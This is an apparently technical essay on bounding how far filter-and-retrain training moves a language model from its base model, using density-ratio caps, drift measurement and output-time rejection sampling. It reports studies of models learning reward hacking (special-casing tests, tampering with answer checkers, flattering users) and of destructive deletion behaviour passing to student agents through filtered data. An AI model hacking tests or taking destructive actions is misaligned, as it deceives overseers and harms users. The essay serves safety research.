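The caps from replay and round limits apply to the training data. They carry over to the model only if it fits that data exactly, which no neural network quite does. Many prompts have only one kept answer in the training set, which is too little to define a distribution, so the network's behaviour on those prompts depends on how it generalizes from its other examples. All prompts also share the same parameters, so an update that favours one kind of answer to coding questions can change the answers to unrelated questions.

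The training loss does not show whether the network respects the limits set on its data, because it is computed only on the kept outputs. Suppose a network reproduces the kept distribution 99 percent of the time and spends the other 1 percent on a harmful output that never appears in the data. Its loss is then above the best possible value by −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per answer. For a 1,000-token answer, that is 0.00001 nats per token, which is too small to notice. But if the base model wrote the harmful output once in a million answers, the output's density ratio relative to the base model is now 10,000.

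### Training on answers that do not cheat

The filter in Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) removed every example of the unwanted behaviour, so a model that fit the filtered data exactly would show none of it after training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. Honest solutions fail the wrong test, so a hack adds a special case to the code to pass it. With a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing them, the model hacked 28 percent of the time. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected ones without hacks, and removed the remaining hacks with a language model as judge and a manual check, which left 146 examples.

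When they fine-tuned the model with the system prompt in place, it hacked less on new problems of the same kind. When they removed the system prompt from the training examples, it hacked significantly more than before. They report that this second model hacked nearly as often as one trained entirely on hacks with the prompt in place. One commenter objected that the comparison is unfair because training with the system prompt present partly teaches the model to follow it.

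The kept answers had honest code, but half of the reasoning traces before the code mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent pointed out that a test was wrong. The same 146 examples also raised hacking in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before this training. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the reasoning causes much of the effect, but they did not train on the code alone, which would have tested this directly.

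The system prompt matters most for the density-ratio guarantee, because the counting argument compares the kept answers with draws from the model under the same prompt. In this experiment the model wrote its answers under one prompt and trained on them under another, so the argument doesn't apply, just as it doesn't apply to STaR's hinted rationales. An ordinary loop keeps each answer with the prompt that produced it, and in the half of the experiment that did this, the model changed in the direction that exact fit predicts. The result is therefore a strong warning about pipelines that swap prompts but weaker evidence against plain loops. The experiment also covered only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

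A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reverses the prompts. The model writes answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them under prompts that permit it. This prevented models from learning to special-case tests, overwrite evaluation functions and flatter users. The filter could keep the same fraction of answers whichever way the prompts are swapped, so a cap calculated from that fraction cannot predict whether hacking will rise or fall.

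Other evidence favours filtering. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can either solve a mathematical reasoning task or tamper with the program that checks its answer. When the researchers removed all hacking examples before supervised fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78. Models in the same study learned to hack when hacking examples made up as little as 1 percent of the fine-tuning data.

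Training on some prompts can also change behaviour on others, which the assumption of exact fit rules out. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, successful hacking on serious-harm tasks rose from 28 to 78 percent after fine-tuning on hacks that did minor harm, although all the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure. How far hacking spreads depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and trained on only some of the types. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models then used the held-out exploits more often, while Qwen models did so only when the prompt asked them to hack.

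### Traits that pass through filtered data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-authors reported that a model can acquire another model's preferences from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the experiment on open models. A system prompt gives a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and the teacher continues sequences of random numbers. A filter keeps only correctly formatted numbers. A "student" that starts from the same base model then trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the system prompt, while a control student trains on numbers from a teacher with no preference.

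In one case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control, which is about a 1,300-fold increase. The increase for a group of answers is a weighted average of the increases for its members, so the probability of at least one answer rose by that factor or more. The number sequences were hard to distinguish from the control's. For a teacher that favoured pandas, a simple classifier separated the two with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A more powerful classifier might have done better, but small differences on the training prompts do not guarantee small differences elsewhere.

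The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals, and stronger with number sequences than with chess moves. The Ministral model showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, go further and attribute the effect to LoRA, a training shortcut that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small matrix added to them. The matrix's rank limits how much it can change the model. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under that prompt, and in 0.9 percent under Qwen's default prompt.

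This is good news for developers who train all the weights, but it also shows a weakness in testing, because a check under the wrong system prompt would have passed the wolf model. Nief and colleagues tested only some of the combinations, and they could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and co-authors found the strongest effects.

Filter-and-retrain loops meet one of the usual conditions for this transfer, since the model that writes the data and the model that trains on them share a base. How much this matters may depend on which weights training starts from. If training continues from the model that wrote the samples, unfiltered samples do not change it on average, because it already fits them, so any systematic change comes from the filter. If every round restarts from the base model, as in ReST-EM, the base model trains on the outputs of a model that was fine-tuned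 from it and has different traits, which is the subliminal-learning setup.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested a dangerous version of this arrangement. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, trained as a teacher to delete files and accounts, wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, and a filter discarded every plan that contained a deletion-related word or tool. Across three training runs, between 64 and 245 plans survived. Students that started from the original Llama model and trained on the surviving plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model.

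Part of the increase did not come from the teacher's deletion training. Students chose destructive actions first in 6.9 percent of cases when their teacher had been trained in the same format on reversible actions, and in 16.4 percent when it had been trained on random harmless tasks. In a more realistic test, where the agent could investigate before acting and its actions took effect, the deletion teacher's students destroyed something in 33.9 percent of episodes, compared with 11.2 percent for the reversible-action teacher's students and 6.4 percent for the original model. Results varied between training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 percent in the first test.

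A language model that audited the filtered plans found only one more to remove, and transfer did not fall. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself may carry information, because the prompts whose plans pass it are no longer a random sample, but they could not establish this. They also used LoRA throughout, so nobody knows whether full fine-tuning would remove the effect.

These results are consistent with a cap measured from the teacher, because the teacher had already deleted things in more than 80 percent of its test tasks. But they contradict the assumption that a filter can remove a behaviour that earlier training made common. In a loop, we therefore can't assume that a later round undoes the earlier rounds' selection just because it discards every visible hack.

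Two recent methods look for the hidden signal outside the visible content of the examples. *A balloon effect* (2026) finds that for one pair of number-writing teachers, 12 percent of the tokens carried the transfer. Training on those tokens alone gave 1.17 times the usual effect, and excluding them gave 0.14 times. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks at the weights instead. A teacher's trait pushes the parameters in the same direction whatever dataset the teacher writes, while the effects of particular tasks vary. The method extracts this common direction without prior knowledge of the trait and removes it, with almost no loss of task performance on the original animal benchmarks. Developers running a filter-and-retrain loop have many datasets from the same model, so they could try this, but the method has been shown on planted preferences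 and not on drift from repeated filtering.

### Measuring the departure from the base model

Since the training data can't settle how far a network has moved, developers have to measure it on the network itself. For each prompt they draw outputs x₁ to x_n from the trained model and calculate the log density ratio of each:

ℓ_i = log p_t(x_i) − log p₀(x_i).

The average of the ℓ_i estimates KL(p_t‖p₀), and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. With a standard deviation of 5 nats and 1,000 outputs, two standard errors are about 0.3 nats. The base model only has to compute the probability of each output, which is much faster than generating one, and nobody has to judge the outputs' quality.

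Developers should calculate p_t with the settings the deployed model will use, including its system prompt and sampling temperature (0.7, for example). They should also report scores for each prompt separately, because a drift of 20 nats on one prompt in a hundred adds only 0.2 nats to the average.

The largest ℓ_i is also worth checking, but it is only a lower limit on the true maximum. If training raises the probability of one output from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, its density ratio is 10,000, yet 10,000 samples have only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Larger samples help slowly, because the trained model has to generate an output before it can be scored. An output with an enormous ratio may be too rare to appear in any feasible sample.

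Developers can avoid this for harms they can name by writing the bad outputs themselves and comparing their log-probabilities under the base and trained models. If a dangerous answer's log-probability rises from −30 to −20, the answer has become about 22,000 times more likely. The trained model would still write it only about twice in a billion attempts, so the comparison would reveal the change long before the answer appeared in samples. The answer could become common within a few more rounds.

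Sampling can also show how much a whole behaviour has increased, as opposed to a particular wording. Let A be the set of outputs that show the behaviour. Then

p₀(A) = E_t[1_A(x)·p₀(x)/p_t(x)],

where 1_A(x) is 1 if x shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, as long as the trained model can still write every output in A that the base model could. If 30 of 3,000 outputs are hacks and the average of p₀/p_t over those 30 is 0.02, the base rate is about 1 in 5,000 and the behaviour has become 50 times as common. In small samples the estimate of the base rate usually comes out too low, because the trained model seldom writes hacks in the base model's old style. The calculated increase is then too high, which is the safer direction for an error.

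### Tokens, answers and tasks

Limits on single tokens are easy to enforce, since a program can compare the two models' next-token probabilities and clip the difference. But the allowed changes multiply over a whole answer, so if each token's probability can rise by 1 percent, a 1,000-token answer can become about 21,000 times more likely.

Penalties have the same problem. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) considers a simple case where the tokens are independent and the reward is their average score, between 0 and 1. Tilting the whole sequence toward high reward with a penalty weight of β gives the same distribution as tilting each token with a weight of m·β, where m is the number of tokens. At β = 0.43, tilting the whole sequence can raise the probability of any output at most about tenfold. To keep that cap for a 1,000-token output when tilting each token, a developer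 needs a weight of about 434. Using 0.43 on each token raises the cap to about 10^1000.

Caps on whole answers also multiply over an agent's steps, as they do for separately selected pairs of responses. The environment's responses have the same probabilities whichever model is acting, so they cancel in the ratio of a whole task record's probability under one model to its probability under the other. That ratio is therefore the product of the ratios for the agent's own outputs. With a cap of 10 per step, a 50-step record could become 10^50 times more likely. Keeping the ratio for the whole task within 10 would require a cap of about 1.047 per step.

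These are worst cases, and a real model will not raise the probability of every token in the same record by the full amount. But destructive sequences are often a series of ordinary commands, and a per-step limit is poorly suited to such sequences.

### Enforcing a limit when the model answers

Developers can also apply the cap to the answers themselves, which makes exact fit unnecessary. The trained model writes an answer x, the base model scores it, and a program accepts it with probability

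min(1, M·p₀(x)/p_t(x)).

One attempt delivers x with probability min(p_t(x), M·p₀(x)). If the program rejects the answer, the trained model writes another. Let A now be the acceptance rate, which is the sum of these probabilities over all answers. The delivered answers follow min(p_t(x), M·p₀(x))/A, so no answer is more than M/A times as likely as under the base model. This cap holds for any prompt, whatever went wrong in training.

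Suppose M = 10 and a model has stayed mostly mild but learned one hidden bad habit. The ratio is below 10 for 99 percent of its answers. The other 1 percent are harmful ones that the base model writes once in 100,000 answers, so their ratio is 1,000 and the program accepts 1 in 100 of them. The acceptance rate is 0.9901 and the cap is 10.1. Harmful answers drop from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,900, and the model has to write only 1 percent more answers.

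The method fails if the whole model has drifted. After two rounds of the worked example, every output has a ratio of 100, so the program rejects nine answers in ten regardless of content, and the answers it accepts have the same distribution as the model's unfiltered answers. The cap M/A is then 10/0.1 = 100, the same as with no check.

Returning a base-model answer after the first rejection fixes this. The probability of x is then min(p_t(x), M·p₀(x)) + (1 − A)·p₀(x), which is at most (M + 1 − A) times p₀(x). The table compares the two designs for the worked example at M = 10.

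| Rounds of training | Answers accepted | Draws per answer if the model retries | Largest ratio if the model retries | Largest ratio with base-model fallback | Mean rank with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.505 |

The fallback makes the limit hold after any number of rounds, but it gives up nearly all the reward from the extra rounds. A check at output time therefore works best as a backstop for a model already close to its limit. Developers can allow R attempts before falling back, which raises the cap to at most R·M + 1.

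The method takes a lot of compute on long answers. If harmless changes of style add 0.01 nats per token, a typical 1,000-token answer has a ratio of about 22,000. At M = 10 the program accepts about one answer in 2,200, and retrying after rejections raises the effective cap back to 22,000. Developers would have to set M near the ratios of ordinary answers, and the check would then block only outputs that the base model would almost never write. Like any cap on the ratio, the check also limits real improvement on problems that the base model rarely solves.

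Two smaller drawbacks are that the base model has to stay in memory and read every answer, and that users can't see an answer until the check is finished.

Related published methods use similar caps. Near access-freeness, which Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed in 2023 to limit copying of copyrighted work, restricts how much more likely a model can be to produce an output than a model that never saw the work. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) compares several models without assuming that anyone knows which are safe. Its algorithm draws an output from one of k models, chosen at random. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the k models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R failed attempts, it declines to answer.

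A single attempt therefore returns an output with probability equal to the average of those s lowest values, which is at most its average probability under any s of the models. Over R attempts, the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models. With only the trained and base models, s = 1 and R = 10, no answer is more than 10 times as likely as under the base model. In the worked example, the pair answers about 65 percent of requests after one round of training and fewer than 10 percent after two, so drift leads to refusals instead of harm. Users who resend a refused request get another R attempts, which adds to the risk.

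*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes consensus sampling as offering partial control. The proposed successor to consensus sampling tracks the acceptance probability after failed attempts and tries to identify which models are unsafe for a given task.

Agents need a different method, because their early actions take effect before anyone can score the whole task. A program can instead track the ratio c between the probability of the record so far under the deployed system and under the base model, and limit the next token to at most M/c times its probability under the base model. The ratio for the whole record then never exceeds M, and nothing has to be rejected afterwards. But harmless changes of wording also raise c, and once c reaches M the agent acts exactly like the base model for the rest of the task.
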